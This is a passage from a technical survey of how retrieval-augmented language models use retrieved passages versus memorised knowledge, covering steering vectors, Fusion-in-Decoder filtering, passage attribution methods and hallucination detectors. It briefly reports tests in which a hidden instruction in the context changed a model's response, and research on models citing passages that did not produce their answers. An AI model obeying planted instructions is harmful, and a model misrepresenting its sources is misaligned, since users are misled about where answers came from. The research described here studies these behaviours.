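Researchers have had larger effects by changing the hidden states directly. In January 2026, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a steering vector from 7,642 examples, each with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. In one example, the question asks which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The relevant passage falsely places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states in the two conditions, and the researchers add it to the hidden state h of chosen tokens:

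v = average state (irrelevant) − average state (relevant)

new h = h + αv

With a positive α, the rest of the network treats a passage as less relevant, which should make the reader more likely to recall a fact, while a negative α should make copying more likely.

The experiments used three models with one or two billion weights. Copying was easier to induce than recall. It needed an α of only −3, compared with +30 for recall, and did less damage to the fluency of the text. Copying could be induced at the subject, the false answer or the last token, whereas recall returned only when the vector was added at the false answer. Attention to that answer then fell, and attention to the subject rose. This supports the earlier finding in Atlas that information about relevance ends up at the answer's tokens.

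"Easier" doesn't mean more often successful. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people and things, Gemma2-2B gave the true answer 66% of the time under the best setting for recall, but gave the passage's answer only 34% of the time under the best setting for copying. The figures for OLMo-2-1B were 25% and 15%. The tasks also differed in that recall required the model to disregard a clear false statement, while copying required it to take an answer from a vague sentence such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry."

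The prompt may explain part of the asymmetry. It told the models to copy the answer from the passage if it was there, and to use their own knowledge only if the answer was missing or unclear. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have affected their measurements.

### What favours memory or the passage

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues reported how 31 models behave without any intervention. Their basic prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They tested 47,299 pairs of a country and a false capital, plus smaller sets of questions about athletes, books, companies and languages.

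Larger models more often recalled an answer instead of copying one (rank correlation 0.53), partly because small models have less to recall. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name the author of any book in the test. In 17 of the 31 models, recall was clearly more common for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such relationship, perhaps because it had seen even the rarer countries often enough.

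The prompt's wording had a much larger effect. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When the question became the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it did so 95% of the time. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. On average, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

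A coherent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false answer increased copying in every model, by a median of 19 points. In some models, the content hardly mattered. For Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the copying rate from 29% to 93%. In one Ministral-3 model, the same text lowered the rate by 38.8 points.

These figures come from raw text prompts, without the chat format and instructions that a RAG product normally uses. The models could write only ten tokens, which left reasoning models too few to reason. The exact rates may not apply to real systems, but their large variation is a good reason not to describe a model as generally relying on its memory or on its passages.

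Other studies also consider the task and how the fact appeared in training. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models rely more on memory when a passage is less plausible, and that a contradictory passage lowers their accuracy even when they are instructed to use only their own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes how often a fact appeared in training from how consistently the model encodes it. For example, the training data may mention a country's prime minister very often but give several names because the office changed hands.

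### When the passage and memory agree

Retrieved passages often confirm what the reader already stores. A test with false passages shows whether the reader uses the passage or its stored knowledge when the two conflict, but not which one it uses when they agree. Brink and colleagues object that such tests confuse the source of an answer with the way a model resolves contradictions.

In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) studied passages that agree with the model's memory. They added passages containing the right answer, written by GPT-4, to 1,209 prompts about known facts. With the passage present, the tracing effect at the last token of the subject was about 10 times smaller in Llama-2 and 35 times smaller in Phi-2. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject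 lowered the probability of the answer by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2 without a passage, but by less than 5% with one. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut" through the passage and make minimal use of memory. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in a companion paper, *From RAGs to rich parameters*.

The results show that the models didn't need memory when the passage contained the answer, but they may still have used it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the general problem, known as overdetermination. When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing one changes little. Suppose a reader gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.90 from memory alone, 0.90 from the passage alone and 0.95 from both. Removing either source lowers the probability by only 0.05, so each would look unimportant if tested separately.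 Tracing has the same weakness. When the passage contains the answer, adding noise to the subject may barely lower the probability, in which case restoring the subject can't raise it much.

Brink and colleagues tried to identify whether an answer came from memory or from the passage without creating a conflict between the two. They trained probes on cases with only one source. Either the model knew a name that they had removed from the passage, or the passage contained a name that the model didn't know. The best probes had an F1 score of 0.96, averaged over the two classes. Classifiers that used only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the probes were not relying on vocabulary alone. But the passage contained the answer in only one condition, so a probe could have learned to detect whether the answer was there. When the answer is both in the passage and in memory, nobody has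 a correct label to check the probe against.

Engineers can still test how changing the passage affects the answer. If a reader answers "Stockholm" both with and without the passage, but "Milan" when the passage names Milan, then the passage and the reader's memory were each enough to produce the original answer, and the passage can override memory. Deleting an outdated passage would then leave the old answer unchanged, while replacing it with a corrected one would probably change the answer. Engineers can't tell from these three runs how much each source contributed to "Stockholm", and the "Milan" result might not hold for another wording or another false answer.

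## How the reader handles unhelpful passages

A retriever usually gives the reader many passages, and most of them may not help, so the reader has to do some filtering of its own. A distracting passage is close to the question in meaning but doesn't support the answer, while a random one is unrelated to the question.

### Encoding passages separately

Fusion-in-Decoder, or FiD, made it practical for a generative reader to use 100 passages at once. Izacard and Grave (2020) built it from T5, an encoder-decoder Transformer, and described it in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. The encoder processes one passage at a time, together with the question and the passage's title. The decoder then writes the answer using the hidden states from all the passages.

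Encoding the passages separately saves a lot of computation because every token in an input attends to every other token. For 100 passages of 250 tokens, each attention head makes 100 × 250², or 6.25 million, comparisons. If the passages were joined into one text of 25,000 tokens, each head would make 625 million.

Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 improved FiD's exact match, the share of answers that match an accepted answer, by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA. Most extractive readers did best with 10 to 20 passages. Izacard and Grave took this as evidence that models like FiD are good at combining information from several passages.

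FiD might instead rely mainly on one good passage, which a longer list is more likely to include. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) took 544 questions that FiD had answered wrongly, where its wrong answer appeared more often in the passages than the right one. They hid enough mentions of the wrong answer to make the two equally frequent, but FiD then got only 44 of the questions right. They suggest that FiD works like a reranker, taking its answer from the passage it treats as most relevant. The test shows that counting mentions doesn't explain most of these errors, but FiD could still combine passages in some other way.

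### Turning attention into a passage score

FiD's decoder draws on the passages through cross-attention. It compares its own hidden state with every passage token, using the same kind of dot product and softmax as a reranker, and then combines the results:

output = W_O · Σⱼ α̃ⱼVⱼ

Here αⱼ is passage token j's score before the softmax, and α̃ⱼ is its weight after it. The decoder computes the value Vⱼ from the encoder's hidden state for the token, and W_O is a learned matrix. The softmax covers the tokens of all the passages, so more attention weight on one passage leaves less for the others.

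In a second paper, *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020), Izacard and Grave used attention to score each passage. They averaged α for the answer's first token over the passage's tokens and all of the decoder's layers and heads. They then used the scores to choose ten of the 100 passages DPR had retrieved. FiD's exact match was 48.2% with all 100 passages, 46.8% with the ten highest-scoring passages, and 42.9% with DPR's own top ten.

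The reader has to process all 100 passages to produce these scores, so Izacard and Grave trained a retriever to predict them. Training on the scores also avoids the need for labelled passages. A common substitute for labels is to count any passage containing the answer as correct, but for "Where was Ada Lovelace born?", this would accept a sentence saying that she died in London.

The retriever's training loss for one question is

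L = Σₚ G̃ₚ (log G̃ₚ − log S̃ₚ)

G̃ₚ is passage p's share of the reader's attention scores after a softmax, and S̃ₚ is its share of the retriever's scores. If the reader's shares for three passages are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the retriever's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.18. The loss is zero when the shares match.

Izacard and Grave repeated the cycle of training a reader, scoring passages and training the retriever. Two rounds starting from BM25's passages raised top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 59.3% to 80.4%. When they started from DPR's passages, accuracy reached 84.3% on the test questions, compared with 79.4% for DPR. The larger version of FiD then improved from 51.4% to 54.4% exact match on Natural Questions and from 67.6% to 72.5% on TriviaQA.

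### Why attention doesn't prove cause

These gains show that attention scores carry information about relevance when averaged over many questions, but not that the highest-scoring passage produced a particular answer.

Attention weight alone doesn't determine how much a token contributes, because the decoder multiplies each weight by a value vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value of length 3 contributes one of length 0.6. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, therefore scored passages by the product of attention weight and value length. This product measures the size of a contribution but not whether it favours the correct answer or a competing one.

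Attention is also a poor training signal for the retriever if the reader isn't good at the task. Li and colleagues trained Contriever on attention from Falcon-1b, a small language model. Before this training, Contriever's hit rate, which measures how often its top five passages contain the answer, was 0.391 on Natural Questions. It rose to 0.645 when they first trained Falcon to answer questions, but fell to 0.030 when they didn't.

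Changing the attention and measuring the effect on the answers tests cause more directly. In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) trained copies of FiD with ten passages per question and varied how many were relevant. The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions.

| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 1 relevant passage of 10 | Tested with 3 relevant passages of 10 |
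|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 69.8% | 88.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 53.9% | 93.0% |

The copy trained with one relevant passage learned to be more selective than the copy trained with three. Given three relevant passages and 57 irrelevant ones, it put 21.8% of its layer 9 attention on the relevant ones, while the other copy put 11.3%. An even spread would have put 5% there.

Akimoto and colleagues then set the ratio of attention between relevant and irrelevant passages to be the same in every copy, and the differences in accuracy shrank. Differences in attention therefore cause part of the differences in accuracy, although the experiment doesn't show which passage produced any one answer.

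Forcing the ratio requires knowing which passages are relevant, which Akimoto and colleagues determined with the help of the known answers. They also tried an adjustment that can work without those labels:

new share of passage i = aᵢ^(1/T) / Σₖ aₖ^(1/T)

Here aᵢ is the passage's original share of attention. If two passages have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, a T of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33, while a T of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. Tuning T on half of the test questions improved accuracy on the other half when the proportion of relevant passages differed from that in training. Engineers who change the retriever may therefore need to readjust the reader.

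### Passages that turn a right answer wrong

In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) found that FiD was much better at ignoring random passages than distracting ones, which BM25 ranked highly but which lacked the answer. For questions that FiD had answered correctly from one good passage, adding four random passages made 2.0% of the answers wrong, while adding four distracting passages made 15.9% wrong.

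Oh and Thorne then gave FiD passages from real searches, adding one at a time and checking the answer each time. For example, if the answers after the first six passages were right, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, then the third passage turned a right answer wrong and the fourth left it wrong. They removed both kinds of passage and ran FiD on the rest.

Selecting passages in this way raised exact match with DPR's top 100 passages from 52.5% to 61.8% on Natural Questions and from 72.3% to 77.6% on TriviaQA. On the test questions, five passages selected this way beat DPR's top five by more than 12% on Natural Questions and 8% on TriviaQA. The gain was smaller with other retrievers. With Contriever, for example, exact match on Natural Questions rose from 50.7% to 53.0%.

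A deployed system could not select passages this way because the method checks FiD's output against the known answer. The method also gives FiD up to 100 attempts at each question and favours passages that happened to lead to the right answer. The gain of roughly 10 points therefore suggests how much a perfect filter might help, but an engineer could not expect the same gain from a real one.

Strict scoring inflates the gain from selecting passages. Oh and Thorne examined 100 passages that had apparently turned a right answer wrong and traced 51 of the cases to problems with the dataset. For example, FiD changed its answer about when a King Kong ride burned down from "2008" to "June 1, 2008", which counted as an error. When they repeated the comparison with language models judging whether answers meant the same thing, five selected passages beat the full 100 by 5.8 points with GPT-3.5 as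 the judge and 5.7 points with Claude 2.

The other 49 cases were real errors, and in 43 of them the new answer appeared in the added passage. One question asked for the real name of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film. The added passage described a fictional world in which Mary Jane Watson is an actress who plays Gwen Stacy, and FiD changed its answer to Mary Jane Watson.

Oh and Thorne also tried to find harmful passages without using the answer. With DPR's top 20 passages, exact match was 50.2%. Keeping only the passages above an attention threshold lowered it to 49.5% with the loosest threshold and 46.6% with the strictest. Izacard and Grave's selection also lost some accuracy. Attention can therefore help shorten a list of passages, but it doesn't reliably remove the harmful ones.

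In the 1,091 cases where an added passage turned a right answer wrong, a passage that had earlier made the answer right got the most attention 40.6% of the time. A harmful passage got the most attention only 26.3% of the time, yet 67.7% of the new wrong answers appeared in one. The passage with the most attention is therefore often not the source of the answer.

Training classifiers to separate helpful from harmful passages didn't work either. The classifiers were 74 to 76% accurate, but about 77% of the test passages were helpful, so labelling every passage as helpful would have done as well.

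### When a model declines to answer

FiD learns its task from questions paired with passages, but most current readers are general-purpose language models, which can also decline to answer. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, all released in 2025. They used 200 questions from each of the datasets TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They called a question easy for a model if the model could answer it without a passage and hard if it couldn't.

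GPT-5 labelled the retrieved passages as relevant or distracting, and the random passages came from searches for other questions. For a question about who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, the relevant passage named Jimi Hendrix, the distracting one promoted a music programme about the festival, and the random one was about film casting.

The table shows how Gemma did on easy TriviaQA questions when given one passage. The base version was only pretrained, while the instruction-tuned version was then trained to follow instructions.

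| Passage | Base: right | Base: abstained | Tuned: right | Tuned: wrong | Tuned: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

When given an unhelpful passage, the tuned version rarely gave the answers it could give without any passage. It usually abstained, but distracting passages also led to many wrong answers. The tuned versions of Llama and Qwen did better with random passages on the same dataset, answering correctly 38.7% and 33.9% of the time, but on PopQA both were right less than 1% of the time.

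Yeh and Li conclude that instruction tuning can suppress a model's use of its own knowledge. The prompt may be partly responsible, but they don't print the instruction they gave with each question. If that instruction told the models to answer from the document, abstaining was the correct response to a random passage, and the base model may have answered only because it was worse at following the instruction.

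Other experiments suggest the prompt could matter a lot. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, rewording the question was enough to make Qwen3-14B recall capitals. In Fayyaz and colleagues' test, a misleading passage without an answer hardly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, so instruction-tuned models don't always stop using their memory. Repeating Yeh and Li's test with explicit permission to answer from memory would show how much of the abstention comes from the prompt.

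### Several passages and their order

Yeh and Li also gave the models one relevant passage with three unhelpful ones, and then all 20 retrieved passages without filtering. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with one relevant passage alone. The results are averaged over the three models and four datasets, with equal weight for each combination.

| Passages | Easy questions | Hard questions |
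|---|---|---|
| One relevant and three random | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| One relevant and three distracting | −5.5 | −13.7 |
| All 20 retrieved | 0.0 | −9.0 |

A single relevant passage prevents most of the abstention. Yeh and Li conclude that systems may need less aggressive filtering, since the models can suppress noise when good evidence is present. That is reasonable for easy questions, which need retrieval least. On hard questions, distracting passages still lowered scores considerably, by up to 23.9 points for Qwen on PopQA. Some of the hard sets had fewer than 50 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise.

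Passage order doesn't affect FiD, because it encodes the passages separately and gives the decoder no information about which came first. Oh and Thorne confirmed this by shuffling them. An ordinary language model reads the passages as one continuous text, and Oh and Thorne cite research showing that its answers can change with the order and that it can fail to use information in the middle. Yeh and Li shuffled their passages, which reduces this bias on average but doesn't measure it. Order also makes it harder to identify which passages harm a language model's answers, because five passages can appear in 120 orders and a passage that does harm in one might be harmless in another.

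### Small shifts that change the answer

Yeh and Li studied the filtering inside the models by comparing hidden states at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. They plotted these states along the two directions of greatest variation. In the final layer of the tuned models, a random passage moved the state far from its position without a passage, while a relevant passage moved it only a little. Larger shifts were associated with more abstention, and random passages caused a much smaller shift in the base models.

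The link with abstention is partly expected. A refusal usually starts with different words than an answer, so the state used to predict the first word should differ too.

In Llama 4, the states for relevant, distracting and random passages largely overlapped at layer 12. The states for random passages had separated from the other two by layer 23, but those for relevant and distracting passages only began to separate at about layer 35 and never did so completely. This fits the accuracy results, in which distracting passages lowered accuracy more than random ones when a relevant passage was present.

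In the later layers, the states for relevant passages also moved closer to the states without a passage. Yeh and Li infer that these layers increasingly favour the model's own knowledge and limit the influence of the passage. This seems to conflict with the evidence that readers readily copy answers from passages, but a small change in a hidden state can have a large effect on the answer. Leaving out a final rescaling, the model's preference for answer A over answer B is

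preference = (w_A − w_B) · h

Here h is the final hidden state, and w_A and w_B are the output layer's vectors for the two answers. Suppose h is (10, 1) and w_A − w_B is (0, 1), so the preference is 1 and the model chooses A. Moving h to (10, −1) shifts it by only 2 but reverses the choice, while moving it to (2, 1) shifts it by 8 and leaves the preference at 1.

Yeh and Li's own results show that small shifts can matter. The hard questions are those the models couldn't answer without a passage, yet the tuned Gemma got 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions right with a relevant one. On easy questions, the states should be close whether the model copied or recalled the answer, because both lead to the same words. A linear probe also perfectly separated Llama's final states with a relevant passage from those without one on TriviaQA, so the passage had clearly changed the states.

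Distance therefore can't show how much a passage influenced the answer, or whether the later layers reduce that influence. Yeh and Li didn't intervene on the hidden states. Patching states layer by layer from a run with a relevant passage into a run without one would be a better test.

### A filter with visible weights

Some researchers give the model a separate filter instead of relying on its attention. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, keep the passages out of the prompt. A small encoder turns each passage token into a vector cⱼ, and a learned gate assigns the token a weight:

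γⱼ = σ(u · cⱼ + v · h + a)

wⱼ = μⱼγⱼ

new h = h + α · LayerNorm(Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ)

In these formulas, h is the language model's hidden state at the last token, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and u, v, a and α are learned. The position weight μⱼ is also learned and the same for every question. LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard size. Training penalizes the average gate value, which encourages the filter to let fewer tokens through.

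An engineer can read the weight of every token, which is an advantage over filtering hidden inside a large model. In the one example Chen and colleagues show, the filter consistently gives high weights to the correct answer, "Iraq". But they don't test whether changing those weights changes the model's answer.

The formula also prevents the question from changing how the gate ranks tokens. The encoder processes passages without the question, so the question affects the gate only through v · h, which is the same for every token. Suppose u · cⱼ is 2 for "Iraq" and −1 for "the", and a is 0. If v · h is 1, the gates are 0.95 and 0.50. If v · h is −1, they are 0.73 and 0.12. The gap changes, but "Iraq" has the higher gate in both cases. The gate may therefore have learned what answers usually look like, much as the linear probe in Reichman and Heck's experiment may have learned what correct passages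 look like.

Low weights don't necessarily mean that the model received less from the passages. If every weight fell by half, LayerNorm would scale the sum back up and the model would receive the same vector.

The filter as a whole seems to help. When Chen and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the retrieved text with unrelated medical text, ReFilter's accuracy fell less than that of the methods they compared it with. It was also less sensitive to shuffled passages than a standard RAG system. The gate's own contribution is less clear. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the gate lowered the average score on four datasets from 25.2 to 24.4 but raised the scores on two of them.

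## Finding which passages produced a given answer

Zhu and colleagues thought hardly anyone could establish which knowledge went into a given answer. An obvious test for retrieved passages is to remove one, run the reader again and see whether the answer changes. This works well when only one passage contains the answer, but retrieved passages often repeat each other and may also repeat what the reader has stored in its weights.

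### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the probability that the reader gives its original answer when it receives only the passages in the set S. Leave-one-out scores passage i by how far this probability drops when that passage alone is missing from the full set N:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose passages A and B both name Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. The reader answers "Stockholm" with probability 0.2 when it receives neither passage and 0.9 when it receives either or both. Removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each scores 0. Removing both would cut the probability to 0.2, but an engineer might conclude from the scores that neither passage mattered.

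*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how useful each passage is by giving the reader one passage at a time. Here, that method would instead overstate the passages' total effect. Each passage alone raises the probability by 0.7, so the two scores add up to 1.4, twice the passages' combined effect.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the combined effect among the passages. Imagine adding the passages one at a time and noting how much each raises the probability when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all n! possible orders:

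φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(passages before i, plus i) − v(passages before i)]

Whichever of A and B comes first adds 0.7, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each passage a Shapley value of (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35, and the two values add up to the combined effect of 0.7.

The equal split follows from the formula and may not match what happened inside the reader. If the reader had copied "Stockholm" from A and ignored B, each would still get 0.35, because v measures only the answer's probability.

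Shapley values also don't measure memory's contribution, which here is part of the starting probability of 0.2. If the reader could answer with probability 0.9 from memory alone, both passages would score 0 under either method, even if the reader had copied from one of them. Treating memory as a third contributor would require running the reader without its memory of the fact, but removing one fact cleanly is hard, as the editing experiments described earlier show.

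Computing exact Shapley values takes one run for each subset of the passages, or 32 runs for five passages and more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the computation feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step of its method also assumes that the documents are independent. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

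### Estimating the scores from fewer runs

A cheaper approach is to try a few random removals and fit a simple formula to the results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) did this in *ContextCite*, usually treating each sentence of the context as a separate source. In each run, every sentence has an even chance of staying in. The program computes the probability f that the model would still give its original statement, then fits

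log [f / (1 − f)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vⱼ is 1 if sentence j was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the fitted weight wⱼ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it also reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

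Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the statement's probability fell, and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. On two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. Attention did almost as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

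In tests where an instruction hidden in the context changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each.

With 32 runs, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be reused for every statement in the answer. *TokenShapley* (2025), which estimates Shapley values for individual tokens from stored vectors, reports results comparable to ContextCite's on news summaries.

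Repetition is still a problem. The best-fitting formula (without LASSO's penalty) gives passages A and B the same positive weight, which is an improvement on leave-one-out. But it predicts probabilities of 0.38, 0.79 and 0.96 with neither passage, one or both, when the true values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9.

With ten copies of the fact, the method usually fails. A random removal takes out all ten only once in 1,024 runs, so 32 runs have about a 3% chance of including such a removal. Otherwise the probability never drops and all ten sources score about 0, while the Shapley value of each would be 0.07. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble when many sources repeat a fact, and suggest testing the formula on a few extra runs. Here the extra runs would probably miss the problem too, because they are also unlikely to remove all ten copies.

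ContextCite can also miss a source when the model derives one statement from another. If the model has already written "He was born in 1990", it can derive "He is 34 years old" from that, so removing the passage that gave his birth year may barely affect the second statement. If the model could have stated a fact without the supporting passage, that passage can get a low score whether or not the model used it.

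### Citations that support and citations that explain

RAG products often prompt the model to cite its sources as it writes. This takes little extra computation, but a passage can support a statement without having caused it. If the model generates "Berlin is the capital of Germany" from its parameters and then cites a passage that agrees, a user who checks the citation won't be able to tell that the passage didn't produce the answer.

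*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. It uses the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers without regard to the passages and then looks for one that agrees.

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained for RAG, on Natural Questions with five passages per question. They took a short statement for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. The bare phrase is not evidence for the statement, so the model should not cite the altered passage for it. They then ran the model again.

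| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The original statement reappeared in 63 to 70% of the new answers. For random passages, the model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 such cases.

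Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but they measured this rate on passages they had altered to attract a citation. The rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. In the second and third rows, the passage that originally supported the statement may still have been in the context, so the model may have taken its answer from there and cited the altered passage as well. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can attract citations, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the added phrase would not change how the model produced its answer.

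In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) patched internal values between two runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what causes a model to add a citation. In one run the model received a relevant passage, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it received a similar sentence about something else. They measured the difference between the model's score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and its score for a full stop.

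Copying the internal value at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Because the question was the same in both runs, the copied value must carry information about the passage, probably that the name had already appeared there. The hidden state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names and may determine whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer.

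Another of their results supports the idea that the two processes are partly separate. A 20% increase in the strength of the components they had found restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers. The evidence for shallow name matching is less clear. The irrelevant passages were about other subjects, so a model that checked relevance carefully would also cite only when the names matched. Testing the model with a passage about Uganda's rivers would show whether the name alone is enough to produce a citation. They also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check how much the two processes overlap.

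*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations. The removal test is a form of leave-one-out, so it would again miss passages A and B.

### Detectors that use internal signals

Removing passages requires extra runs of the model, so other researchers have looked for signs inside the model as it generates the answer. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect hallucinations, defined as statements that the retrieved passages contradict or don't support. It computes two scores for each token of the answer.

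The external context score, E, measures how closely an answer token matches the passage tokens that an attention head attends to most. The program takes the 10% of passage tokens with the most attention from that head and averages their last-layer hidden states. E is the cosine between this average and the answer token's own last-layer hidden state.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The program applies the output layer to the hidden state before and after the feed-forward layer, which gives two sets of word probabilities, p and q. It then measures how far apart they are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

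P = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

If the layer changes the probabilities of two words from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, P is about 0.10. If it changes nothing, P is 0.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on average for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores for hallucinated answers. ReDeEP combines the two by adding up the knowledge scores of chosen layers and subtracting the context scores of chosen heads:

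H = α Σ P − β Σ E

A regression sets α and β, and a higher H means hallucination is more likely. The chosen heads tend to copy tokens from the context. Adding noise to their attention, or amplifying the chosen feed-forward layers, disrupted truthful answers more than doing the same to other components. The components therefore affect the answers, but this doesn't establish that the scores measure what their names suggest.

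The table shows results for a version of ReDeEP that scores chunks of text instead of tokens. AUC is the chance that a hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. RAGTruth and Dolly are sets of answers with hallucination labels.

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other method | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
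| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to questions about companies' financial reports. They computed both scores only for chunks, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In this model they found no link between copying heads and the heads whose context scores signalled hallucination, so they used every head and layer. They reduced the resulting 476 scores to 341 and combined them with a trained classifier instead of ReDeEP's weighted sum.

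They also tested whether the classifier, trained on Qwen's own answers, transfers to another model's answers. They had Qwen process answers written by GPT-4.1-mini and computed the scores from Qwen's internal values. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Detector | Qwen3-0.6B's answers | GPT-4.1-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 31.5 | 44.8 |
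| RAGAS, a commercial tool | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 84.4 | 76.9 |

InterpDetect still performed well, and the internal scores were far more useful than Qwen's own judgments. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, it detected 94% of the hallucinations, but 37% of the answers it flagged contained no hallucinations. Computing the scores took an average of 42 seconds per example. Other models produced the labels, so the classifier may have learned some of their mistakes.

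The transfer result also means that the scores can work without information about how a model produced the answer. InterpDetect used none of GPT-4.1-mini's internal values, so it measured whether the text fits the document rather than what GPT-4.1-mini used to write it.

Both scores are ambiguous when the passage and the model's memory agree. If a model recalls "Stockholm" while an attention head focuses on "Stockholm" in the passage, the context score can be high without any copying. The knowledge score depends on how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction, so a layer that strengthened a copied word would raise it just as recall would. Farahani and Johansson found that feed-forward layers contributed to copying in Atlas.

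Newer detectors face the same difficulty. *INTRYGUE* (2026) describes LUMINA, which compares a model's predictions given relevant and random passages, but the predictions may hardly differ if the model already knows the answer. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that most detectors do well when the passage agrees with the model's knowledge. But they are judging whether an answer is a hallucination, and a remembered answer that matches the passage isn't one.

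### Testing the methods on remembered answers

Abbas, Zia and Windridge tested ten methods in *Cited but Unused* (November 2026), using answers whose source they had tried to establish independently. They made counterfactual passages by replacing a date or other number throughout, and used them to sort the answers into those the model remembered and those that came from the passages.

Of the answers that could be classified, the share that were remembered ranged from 1.2% in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen2.5-14B at 13.3%. An earlier version left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still find the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

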